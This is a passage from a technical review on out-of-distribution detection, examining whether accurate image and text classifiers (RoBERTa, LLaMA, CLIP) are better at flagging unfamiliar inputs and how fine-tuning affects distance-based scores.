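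Zheng and colleagues then tested the same Bixby classifiers on the chat set. The one trained with the unlabelled mixture had an AUROC of 92.76%, four points higher than plain MSP. Its accuracy was still 90.41%, because only the OOD inputs had changed.

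## The correlation found in image classifiers

Neither side in the intent dispute measured how accuracy and detection vary together across many classifiers. Image researchers have, because they can download hundreds of trained networks and run them all on the same test images. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue, much as Zheng and Chen do, that a classifier that is good at telling its own classes apart is also good at detecting images from other classes. This task is usually called open-set recognition, and it involves semantic shift with little or no change of source.

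### Across datasets and networks

Vaze and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network in three ways. One was ordinary cross-entropy training, with MSP as the detection score. The other two, ARPL and ARPL+CS, learn a point for each class that represents everything outside it, and score an image by its distance from these points. ARPL+CS also trains on generated examples meant to be confusing. For each benchmark, the researchers trained the network on some classes and treated the rest as unknown. TinyImageNet, the hardest benchmark, had 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. They repeated each experiment with five different splits of the classes and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC.

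Much of that correlation probably comes from differences between the benchmarks, which range from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet. An easy benchmark tends to raise both accuracy and detection scores, whatever the method. A developer choosing between classifiers for a single set of classes needs to know whether the correlation holds when the classes stay the same.

Their experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is closer to that situation. They took networks of several designs, all trained on the same 1,000 classes, and tested them on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The "hard" set was close to the known classes in ImageNet's tree of categories, and the "easy" set was far from them. The correlation was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy set. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was 0.99 and 1.00 respectively.

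One network, a vision transformer, did not fit the trend on either set. Its developers had pretrained it on a larger version of ImageNet that included some of the classes in both "unknown" sets.

### Raising accuracy on purpose

Vaze and colleagues also tried to improve detection by improving the classifier. They kept the small network and TinyImageNet, and changed the training a step at a time. These are the main steps, with results in percent:

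| Step | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the training data, MSP as score | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Same training, highest logit as score | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 passes, with a smoother decrease in the learning rate | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images) | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 passes | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Gradual increase in the learning rate at the start | 82.5 | 78.4 |
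| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Accuracy and AUROC rose together, with a correlation of 0.93, but not at a constant rate. Longer training with a better schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1, added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC, so it must have helped detection in some way that accuracy hardly reflects.

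The experiment also supports Zheng and Chen's suspicion of weak baselines. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for plain MSP on TinyImageNet, using networks trained for only 30 passes over the data. With the improved training, MSP reached 82.7%. The highest-logit score, also with improved training, came within 0.03 points of ARPL+CS on average over six benchmarks, even though ARPL+CS had similarly improved training.

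Vaze and colleagues suggest that the correlation arises because accurate classifiers give more trustworthy probabilities, and that the length of the feature vectors also contributes. When they trained on six classes of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the vectors of known images grew much more than those of unknown images. Longer feature vectors tend to produce higher logits, so this difference in length would help the highest-logit and energy scores.

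*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a collection of 3.1 million images for detection research, reports the reverse experiment. As the amount of training data shrank, accuracy fell and FPR95 got worse. Detection suffered most for unknown images that were close in meaning to the known classes, while the least related images were affected only after much larger cuts in the data. Withholding training data is one of the tests missing from the intent dispute, and the result here supports Zheng and Chen. But less data also means poorer features, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from the other effects of training on more examples.

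### The most accurate classifiers

The correlation is weaker among the most accurate classifiers. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers with MSP. For each classifier, they sorted the unknown classes into eleven levels of difficulty by how confident the classifier was on them. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.65 overall and between 0.6 and 0.73 at most levels. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, it was 0.34 to 0.43.

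Some of that drop is expected, because a correlation usually shrinks when one of the quantities varies less. But another measure correlated with detection better than accuracy did in the same group. Galil and colleagues also calculated how well each classifier's confidence ranked its correct predictions above its wrong ones, using known classes only. The correlation of this measure with detection was 0.4 to 0.5 over all classifiers and 0.54 to 0.77 among the top fifth. It seems more useful than accuracy for choosing between two accurate classifiers and, like accuracy, it needs no OOD inputs.

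The 525 classifiers differ in design, size and pretraining as well as accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) removes some of these differences by comparing 56 networks with the same design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. It uses 21 detection scores and eight sets of OOD images, mostly through *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a shared platform for comparing detectors.

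Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then got worse. Krumpl and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.38 up to that level, −0.08 above it and 0.04 overall. These figures seem to pool the results for every score, so differences between scores weaken the correlations. Rank correlations calculated from their table of each network's average AUROC are much stronger, at about 0.74 for the 29 networks less accurate than the original and −0.54 for the 26 more accurate ones.

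The most accurate network, trained with an updated recipe from the software library TorchVision, had an accuracy of 80.9% and an average AUROC of 74.3%. A network trained to resist deliberately misleading images had almost the same AUROC, 74.5%, with an accuracy of only 56.2%.

Networks with the same accuracy can differ in how well they detect out-of-distribution images, depending on how they were trained. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered versions of an image, and MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, both gave an accuracy of about 77.6%. Average AUROC was 89.7% with AugMix and 84.1% with MixUp. Krumpl and colleagues found that heavy regularisation like MixUp's compresses the features and narrows the range of the highest logits, so known and unknown images overlap more. The drop in AUROC was steep for scores such as ReAct, which clips unusually high activations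 and works best on conventionally trained networks. It was negligible for GRAM, which compares correlations between features in several layers with those from the training data.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found a similar effect on CIFAR10, but only for some unknown images. Training with MixUp raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the average AUROC of the energy score on images from other datasets fell from 94.5% to 83.5%. On images from held-out classes, it rose from 90.3% to 90.6%. A training method can therefore worsen detection of images from other datasets without worsening detection of new classes.

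They also report that accuracy and detection are positively related on small datasets and negatively related on large ones. This finding deserves less weight because they compared only three training methods, one of which uses real outlier images. Even on CIFAR10, a small dataset, ordinary training gave the highest accuracy of the three but the lowest average AUROC when the energy score was used to detect images from other datasets.

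Faulty test sets could make accurate classifiers look worse at OOD detection than they are. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that in some OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images contain an object from an ImageNet class. A classifier that confidently recognises such an object is right, but its confidence lowers its AUROC. This can't explain all of the decline that Krumpl and colleagues found, because the decline also appeared with handwritten digits, which are not an ImageNet class.

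### Part of the correlation is arithmetic

Accuracy can affect AUROC even if a classifier gets no better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $A_{\text{right}}$ the AUROC when the only IND inputs are those the classifier gets right, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC when they are those it gets wrong. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by how often the classifier is right and wrong:

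$$\text{AUROC} = a \, A_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \, A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose $A_{\text{right}}$ is 90% and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 50%. A classifier with 95% accuracy then has an AUROC of 88%, and one with 60% accuracy has an AUROC of 74%. The second classifier's AUROC is lower only because it misclassifies more IND inputs, and it tends to give the misclassified ones low scores.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 image classifiers, most of them on data with wrong labels, and tested 20 detection scores on each. MSP's detection performance had the strongest correlation with accuracy, but its median $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was about 50%, no better than guessing. For every score, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ had little or no correlation with accuracy.

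In the ImageNet results of Krumpl and colleagues, the gap between $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ depends heavily on the score. MSP had an $A_{\text{right}}$ of 90.7% and an $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of 67.7%, while the nearest-neighbour score had 89.1% and 84.0%. For GRAM both were 89.7%, so turning wrong answers into right ones would not by itself change its AUROC.

Arithmetic doesn't explain all of the correlation. In the same study, $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ both rose and then fell as accuracy increased. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that different kinds of labelling error at the same rate led to similar accuracy but different detection performance. Errors spread evenly over all images did the most harm.

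The formula also applies to the intent dispute, where both groups used MSP. Their plain classifiers differed by 3.57 points in accuracy. With the 40-point gap between $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ from the example, that would change AUROC by 1.4 points, most of the 1.97 points observed. After both groups added generated sentences, accuracy differed by 5.31 points, which would account for 2.1 of the 6.6 points of AUROC. Even the largest possible gap, 100 points, would account for only 5.3, so something besides the number of mistakes must have differed between the two classifiers.

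Whether these low scores are a fault depends on how the detector is used. If an assistant rejects a supported request that it would have misunderstood, the user may be better off, but the low score for that request still lowers the detector's AUROC.

### What carries over to text

Almost all current text classifiers start from a pretrained encoder, so for text, the vision transformer that Vaze and colleagues treated as an exception is closer to the normal case. BERT's pretraining text covers far more topics than any set of intents. Such broad pretraining can help detection even without any training on the classes. For example, CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. Galil and colleagues found that the best version of CLIP, used this way, detected unknown classes better than 96% of the other models they tested. Wang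 and colleagues found that CLIP did not fit their trend, whether it was used this way or fine-tuned.

But pretraining doesn't remove the problem of misclassified inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on half the classes in a set of bird species or aircraft models, with some of the labels wrong. This is much like fine-tuning an encoder on some of a bank's intents and testing it on the rest. All 20 scores still did poorly at separating misclassified images of known classes from images of unknown classes.

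Accuracy also varies less in text. The ImageNet networks of Krumpl and colleagues range from about 55% to 81%, whereas the CLINC150 classifiers in the dispute range from 88% to 97%. By the arithmetic above, again with a 40-point gap, one more point of accuracy at 97% would add only 0.4 points of AUROC. Vaze and colleagues noticed that their trend was less clear at very high accuracies, possibly because AUROC was also close to its maximum. The later decline on ImageNet may not carry over to text, since it came largely from training recipes that ordinary fine-tuning on intents does not require.

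The OOD queries in CLINC150 are close in style to its IND queries, so detecting them resembles detecting new classes from the same image collection, where the evidence for a positive correlation is strongest. Detecting CLINC150 queries with a classifier trained on newsgroup posts is more like detecting images from another dataset. MixUp made that kind of detection much harder on CIFAR10, even though it raised accuracy.

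## Fine-tuning can raise accuracy while detection gets worse

Comparing different classifiers doesn't show whether accuracy or some other difference between them affects detection. Measuring both accuracy and detection repeatedly while training a single classifier is more informative. Uppaal and colleagues did this with the encoder RoBERTa. With some detection scores and some OOD inputs, accuracy rose while detection got worse.

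### One encoder over ten epochs

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, for ten epochs (passes through the training data). In their main experiments, the IND dataset was 20NewsGroups, a set of posts to internet newsgroups on 20 topics. The OOD inputs came from seven other datasets, including RTE, a logical inference test built from short passages from news and Wikipedia.

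They compared three training objectives. The first was ordinary cross-entropy. The second, task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT), continues the encoder's pretraining on the newsgroup posts by having it predict hidden words, then fine-tunes it with cross-entropy. The third, supervised contrastive learning, adds a loss term that pulls the features of posts on the same topic together and pushes those of posts on different topics apart.

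Before any fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 0% on RTE, so it wrongly accepted none of the passages. Its FPR95 on the other six datasets was at most 1.2%. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, FPR95 on RTE rose to 24.8% even with contrastive learning, the best of the three objectives.

These are the results on RTE during training with cross-entropy, with AUROC for each score, in percent:

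| Epochs | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | – | – | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 84.9 | 93.4 | 96.1 |
| 4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 85.9 | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| 7 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 91.9 | 94.2 |
| 10 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 | 94.5 |

Accuracy rose by 6.7 points from the first epoch to the tenth, while Mahalanobis AUROC fell by 1.6 points. AUROC fell further with TAPT, from 95.5% to 91.9%, as accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.1%.

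But the decline is mostly limited to the distance scores. With cross-entropy, MSP improved by 7.6 points and energy hardly changed. With TAPT, MSP rose by 2.2 points and energy fell by 3.5. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC over the ten epochs of cross-entropy training is 0.98 for MSP and −0.77 for Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the published numbers. The ten epochs come from one run, so they aren't independent, and anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. Still, the two correlations have opposite signs for the same network and test inputs.

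Zheng and Chen's dispute with Marek and colleagues was about MSP, so this decline doesn't directly contradict their claim. Some of MSP's improvement follows arithmetically from the higher accuracy, as it did for images. With the 40-point gap assumed earlier between correctly and wrongly classified inputs, 6.7 more points of accuracy would add 2.7 points of AUROC. MSP also barely improved at the usual threshold, with an FPR95 of 68.7% after one epoch and 68.4% after ten. Although its AUROC rose with accuracy, it was still 11 points below that of Mahalanobis distance at the end, so MSP remained the worse score to use.

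The accuracy in the first row is only 5.3% because the final layer still had random weights, so the predictions were guesses among 20 topics. The features may still contain plenty of information about the topics. Assigning each post to the nearest class mean, as computed for Mahalanobis distance, would probably give an accuracy well above 5%. The fall in detection from 100% shows that fine-tuning changes the encoder in a way that harms these scores, but it is not a comparison between a weak and a strong classifier. Comparing the first and tenth epochs is fairer, and detection falls much less between them.

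Detection can change even when accuracy barely does. Uppaal and colleagues also trained on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and tested a background shift by using film-review sentences from another dataset, SST-2, as OOD inputs. With cross-entropy, accuracy was 93.8% after one epoch and 93.9% after ten. Over the same epochs, Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 95.1% to 89.3%, while MSP AUROC rose from 69.9% to 78.1%.

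Nearly all of these numbers come from single runs. Uppaal and colleagues say that averages over three runs gave similar results, but the averages they report match the single-run numbers to the last digit, which is very unlikely for independent runs. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because other researchers have found it too.

### New classes from the same source

The result reverses when the OOD inputs come from the same source as the training data. Uppaal and colleagues tested this by training on some classes of NewsCategory, a dataset of HuffPost news, and using the others as OOD inputs. They kept near-duplicate classes, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", on the same side of the split.

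Without fine-tuning, the encoder did badly here. Its nearest-neighbour AUROC was 81.6% and its Mahalanobis AUROC was 55.0%, barely better than guessing. Ten epochs of fine-tuning with the contrastive objective raised these to 92.5% and 87.7%. The main results table gives the same numbers for cross-entropy, apparently by mistake. The epoch-by-epoch results for cross-entropy are 92.4% and 88.7%, so it also improved detection.

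Detection did not always improve with accuracy during fine-tuning. With cross-entropy, the nearest-neighbour score reached 92.7% in the first epoch, when accuracy was 74.5%, and did not improve further as accuracy rose to 89.0%. Mahalanobis distance, MSP and energy kept improving, by about 6 to 11 points of AUROC.

The geometry of the features helps to explain both results. Before fine-tuning, all the newsgroup posts form one tight cluster. The topics overlap almost completely, since the average angle between two topic centres is only 1.5 degrees, while the average post is 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own topic. This overlap doesn't affect the detection of RTE passages, which form a separate cluster, but it makes new classes of news much harder to detect because they fall inside the same cluster as the known ones.

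Cross-entropy training breaks up the single cluster. After one epoch, the centres of the newsgroup topics are about 90 degrees apart. The average post is 24 degrees from its own topic's centre after one epoch and 14 degrees after ten. New classes of news tend to fall outside the clusters of the known classes. Before fine-tuning, the average angle to the nearest class centre is only 0.1 degrees larger for new classes than for known ones, but after one epoch it is more than 12 degrees larger.

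RTE passages become harder to detect because the fine-tuned encoder places them among the topic clusters, often between the most similar ones. Yet the average gap between RTE passages and newsgroup posts, measured the same way, grew from 26.6 to 29.7 degrees during fine-tuning, while Mahalanobis AUROC fell. A larger average gap can occur alongside a worse ranking if more individual inputs overlap. Separate and broken-up clusters therefore only partly explain the worse detection.

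### Sentence length and word order

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined what the encoder loses during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for up to five epochs, kept the checkpoint that performed best on in-distribution validation data, and averaged the results over five runs.

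Four of their eight tests covered background shift and four covered semantic shift. For background shift, they paired SST-2 with IMDB and, for recognising toxic language, a set of tweets with the Wikipedia comments in Jigsaw. Each of these four datasets served once as IND data and once as OOD data. For semantic shift, they held out classes from two news datasets and used the OOD queries in CLINC150 and ROSTD.

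Fine-tuning raised the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 29.9% to 81.0% over the four background shifts, but lowered it from 70.7% to 33.9% over the four semantic shifts. The nearest-neighbour score changed by similar amounts, and the same trade-off appeared with BERT and a larger RoBERTa. On CLINC150, FPR95 fell from 73.3% to 12.3%. A developer who mainly worries about unsupported requests written in the usual style therefore has good reason to fine-tune.

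Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes information that the task doesn't need but that helps detect a change of source. To test this, they saved the encoder at several points while fine-tuning it on SST-2. For each saved version, they trained small separate classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of a sentence from its features alone. One probe predicted the sentence's length, and another predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. If a probe does worse on later versions, the features probably contain less information about that property, or at least hold it in a less accessible form.

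Both probes became less accurate during fine-tuning, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews also fell, while accuracy on SST-2 tended to rise. Chen and colleagues plot these trends for one pair of datasets and say they saw similar ones in other background shifts. The trends fit their explanation but can't establish it, since many other properties of the features must also change. But length is a plausible cue in this case, because an SST-2 sentence has 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average and an IMDB review has 230.

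The perfect results of the encoder without fine-tuning are less impressive if length is such a good cue. Newsgroup posts average 289 tokens and RTE passages 48. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) scored texts by the probability that the language model Llama 2 assigned to the whole text. With newsgroup posts as IND data and SST-2 sentences as OOD inputs, AUROC was 0.8%. They attribute this result to the length of the posts, since every additional word lowers a text's probability. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 99.2% for SST-2 and 93.7% for RTE.

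Length doesn't help to distinguish IMDB reviews from newsgroup posts, because they are nearly as long. With newsgroup posts as IND data, IMDB was also the only dataset on which RoBERTa without fine-tuning was not quite perfect. In the semantic shifts that Chen and colleagues tested, the average lengths of known and unknown inputs differ by at most two tokens, so length can't help much there either. The encoder without fine-tuning was far from perfect on the toxicity data, where lengths differ less than between the film reviews. It accepted 44% of Wikipedia comments when tweets were the IND data, and 74% of tweets when Wikipedia comments were the IND data.

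RoBERTa probably picks up differences in vocabulary and style as well as length. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that a classifier using only word counts could tell the two sources apart in all 12 of its background shifts, with an AUROC of at least 96.7%. That classifier was trained on examples from both sources, so the result shows that strong surface cues exist but doesn't show that an encoder uses them. In a working system, a detector that relies on length would reject a rambling request that the assistant supports and accept a short one that it doesn't support.

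### When the classifier still gives the right answer

The scores also differ in which shifts they can detect. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues compared MSP from a fine-tuned RoBERTa with perplexity from GPT-2, a language model they fine-tuned on the IND texts. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts each word of a text on average, so high perplexity indicates that the text is unfamiliar to the model. Perplexity requires no class labels and has no classification accuracy.

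Perplexity outperformed MSP on 11 of the 12 background shifts. MSP did better on the two semantic shifts, with an AUROC of 78.9% against 60.2% for new classes of news and 88.8% against 75.4% for new classes of Wikipedia article. Arora and colleagues also varied the size of the shift. Perplexity improved as they added more unrelated text to SST-2 sentences, and MSP improved as they moved more news classes from the IND group to the OOD group.

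MSP can fail to detect background shift even when the classifier is accurate on the new data. The classifier trained on SST-2 film reviews had an accuracy of 93.8% on them and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. MSP's AUROC for detecting the Yelp reviews was 57.5%, close to chance. Lower confidence on the Yelp reviews would not have been justified, since the classifier was just as reliable on them.

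Across the 12 pairs, MSP's AUROC tends to be higher when accuracy drops more on the new source, with a correlation of about 0.75 calculated from the published results. MSP tends to detect a background shift when the shift causes mistakes, so a classifier that loses less accuracy on new sources can look like a worse detector.

The same caution applies when fine-tuning makes detection worse. A fine-tuned encoder that stops distinguishing SST-2 sentences from IMDB reviews may be treating similar opinions alike. Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting texts from a new source is still sensible where mistakes have serious consequences, because accuracy often drops on those texts. That seems reasonable for a medical system, but much less so for one that sorts reviews.

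### Keeping the useful features

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping as a compromise. In the cross-entropy run on newsgroup posts, stopping after four epochs instead of ten would lower accuracy by only 0.7 points and raise Mahalanobis AUROC by 1.3 points.

However, most of the decline in detection happens in the first epoch, before early stopping could help. FPR95 rose from 0% to 22.1% in that epoch and then only to 28.5% by the tenth. Early stopping would also hurt performance on the NewsCategory split, where accuracy and detection with Mahalanobis distance both kept improving after the first epoch. Developers would therefore have to know which kind of OOD input to expect before choosing when to stop.

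Linear probing avoids the damage to detection by freezing the encoder and training only the final layer. Distance scores computed from the features then stay the same, however much accuracy improves. But the resulting classifier is weaker. Uppaal and colleagues report about 61% accuracy on newsgroup posts after 100 epochs of linear probing, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. Both figures are for TAPT, so the frozen encoder had presumably already been pretrained further on the posts. The 61% may be lower than linear probing can reach, because the only learning rate they list is 0.00001, which is normal for a whole encoder but very low for training a single layer from scratch.

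Other remedies let the encoder change but try to limit the loss. Chen and colleagues tried several, as well as a combined score that they call GNOME. These are the average FPR95 values, in percent:

| Method | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched encoder | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| RecAdam, an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting | 78.4 | 33.1 |
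| Learning rate of the final layer raised tenfold | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 60.3 | 41.6 |
| Extra loss term that keeps classes a set distance apart | 51.7 | 37.6 |
| GNOME | 36.9 | 36.1 |

All the rows except GNOME use Mahalanobis distance alone. RecAdam and the higher learning rate helped only a little. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning recovered about two fifths of what fine-tuning had lost on background shift, but made detection of new classes worse. These results give some support to the idea that detection gets worse because fine-tuning loses features, since methods meant to preserve those features reduced the damage.

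The extra loss term gives the clearest evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to detection under background shift. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2 reduced the share of IMDB reviews wrongly accepted from 91.3% to 32.6%, while accuracy barely changed, from 94.0% to 93.7%.

GNOME keeps both encoders. For each input, it computes the Mahalanobis distance $d_{\text{pre}}$ in the untouched encoder and $d_{\text{ft}}$ in the fine-tuned one, puts the two on a common scale, and averages them:

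$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on IND validation data, so the method needs no OOD examples, but a second encoder must process every request. On CLINC150, its FPR95 was 14.9%, slightly worse than the 12.3% of the fine-tuned encoder alone. It still accepted 86% of tweets when Wikipedia comments were the IND data.

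Some of the untouched encoder's weakness on new classes comes from how researchers extract its features. Chen and colleagues mostly used the vector of a special token that represents the whole text. When they instead averaged the vectors of all tokens in the first and last layers, the untouched encoder's FPR95 on semantic shift fell from 70.7% to 47.5%, but its FPR95 on background shift rose from 29.9% to 36.0%. Fine-tuning still helped with new classes, but by much less than in the original comparison.

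In image classification, Ming and Li (2023) kept both of CLIP's encoders frozen and instead trained small additions, such as the wording vectors that go with each class name (*How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*). On one collection of object photographs, the best of these methods lowered average FPR95 from 38.0% to 5.9%. However, *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that typical methods of this kind focus on accuracy and do not necessarily improve OOD detection.

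### Larger language models

RoBERTa is tiny by current standards. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) repeated parts of the comparison using LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write out the name of the correct class, instead of adding a classification layer. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

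With newsgroup posts as IND data, there was almost no decline. Mahalanobis AUROC on texts from other datasets was 99.7% before fine-tuning and 99.5% afterwards, when accuracy was 94.4%. A harder test used half of CLINC150's banking intents as IND classes and the other half as OOD inputs. Fine-tuning raised Mahalanobis AUROC on this test from 89.6% to 95.8%.

They also varied the number of training examples per class. The table gives accuracy and AUROC in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Cosine distance is a score based on the angles between feature vectors.

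| Examples per class | Newsgroups: accuracy | Cosine | MSP | Banking: accuracy | Cosine | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3 | 99.1 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 90.5 | 84.6 |
| 5 | 71.3 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 96.2 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 79.6 | 99.6 | 89.3 | 94.9 | 96.8 | 90.2 |
| All | 94.4 | 99.3 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 93.6 |

MSP detection improved with accuracy in both tests, as Zheng and Chen would expect. On newsgroup posts, cosine distance was already near its maximum with one example per class and barely changed when accuracy doubled. On the banking intents, it improved between one and five examples and then levelled off. The distance scores also depend on a validation set that grew with the training set, which may explain part of that early gain.

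How a model is trained seems to matter more than its size. When Liu, Zhan and colleagues put a classification layer on LLaMA and trained it on SST-2, the distance scores declined much as they had with RoBERTa. Training the model to write the class name largely prevented this. Even with this method, detection got worse late in training in some runs on newsgroup posts, and MSP and energy declined most. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still presents the study's main findings as key evidence: language models detect OOD texts well without fine-tuning, fine-tuning can help further, and training them to generate the answer generalises better.

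Zhang, Xiao and colleagues keep the benefits of the original language model by using it alongside the fine-tuned one. They divide the probability that the original model assigns to a text by the probability from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning makes texts like the training data more probable, so a high ratio indicates an unfamiliar text. Length affects both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels out. With newsgroup posts as IND data, the ratio had an AUROC of at least 99.5% on three of the OOD datasets that Uppaal and colleagues used.

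They fine-tuned the model on the IND texts without labels, so again there is no classification accuracy to compare. On CLINC150, the ratio reached an AUROC of 91.7% at best, while Podolskiy and colleagues' method, Mahalanobis distance with an encoder fine-tuned on the intent labels, reached 98.2%. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that labels help so much here because there are 150 intents. On ROSTD, which has far fewer intents, the difference was only 0.4 points.

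## Whether features that separate classes also expose unfamiliar inputs

Behind the claim that accurate classifiers detect better is an argument about features. A classifier that performs well on its own classes, Zheng and Chen argue, has usually captured good features, and good features let it detect OOD inputs too. The argument needs two premises:

1. An accurate classifier has features that tell its known classes apart.
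2. Features that tell the known classes apart also put unfamiliar inputs somewhere else.

Premise 1 is almost true by definition, because the final layer receives only the features and can't separate requests whose features are identical. Premise 2 is true for some kinds of OOD input, but it doesn't follow from premise 1.

### Perfect accuracy without detection

Suppose a phone supports two intents, turning the flashlight on (A) and turning it off (B), and has no Bluetooth. Two numbers describe each request. The first is −1 for "on" and 1 for "off", and the second is 0 for the flashlight and 3 for Bluetooth. A lies at (−1, 0) and B at (1, 0), while the OOD requests to turn Bluetooth on or off lie at (−1, 3) and (1, 3). Assume A and B are equally common, and so are the two OOD requests.

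One encoder keeps only the first number. Its features are −1 for A and 1 for B, so the classifier gets every supported request right. But "turn on the Bluetooth" also has the feature −1, so any score computed from the features gives it the same value as "turn on the flashlight", and AUROC is 50%.

Another encoder keeps both numbers. Its accuracy is also 100%, but the distance to the nearest class mean is 0 for every supported request and 3 for every OOD request, so the AUROC is 100%.

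Even with this encoder, MSP can fail, because detection requires a score that uses the difference the encoder keeps. For an input with features $h$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,h$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second entry of $h$ is 0 in every training example, so training never changes the weights on it. If those weights start at zero, the logits don't depend on the device, and MSP is the same for Bluetooth as for the flashlight.

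The example proves only that a classifier can have perfect accuracy and still detect no out-of-distribution inputs. A pretrained encoder starts with far more information than it needs to predict the labels, and fine-tuning may preserve much of it, although it seems to weaken cues such as sentence length.

Scores differ in how much of the available information they use. Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) compared several scores on the same fine-tuned encoder in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*. On Banking77, a dataset of 77 banking intents, they held out half of the intents as OOD inputs. MSP had an AUROC of 88.3%, and the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 92.3%.

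The Bixby test of Zheng and colleagues is closer to the flashlight example. The classifier had to predict only the subject area of a request, so it needed features that separate alarms from photos, for example, but not features that separate one kind of alarm request from another. This could explain why, with the same classifier, MSP detected small talk much better than it detected the held-out intents.

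Gulati and colleagues found a similar case among newsgroup posts. They trained on 5 of the 20 newsgroups, including one for sales, and rebuilt each post's features from nearby cluster centres. A large error marks a post as unfamiliar. Posts from very different groups formed separate clusters, but some OOD posts offering or seeking things for sale were grouped with the known sales posts. An offer of a one-dollar magazine sample in an electronics group had an error of 0.16, slightly less than the 0.17 of a known post selling a carburettor. A known post asking for unwanted beekeeping equipment had an error of 0.44.

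Features that better recognise sales posts would probably make these OOD posts harder to detect. Someone sorting the posts by content might well classify them as sales too, so some of the apparent failure comes from using the newsgroup as the label.

### Feature collapse and distance awareness

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder gives clearly different inputs nearly the same features. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to prevent it. They call a classifier distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty always rises as an input moves away from the training data.

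An ordinary classifier lacks this property because its confidence depends on how far an input's features are from the boundaries between classes. In the flashlight example, an input with a feature value of 5 would get a higher MSP than any real request to turn the flashlight off, even though no training example is near it.

Liu, Lin and colleagues give two conditions that together make a network distance aware. The output layer must respond to distance between features, and the encoder must preserve distance between inputs. They express the second condition as

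$$L_1 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \leq \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \leq L_2 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

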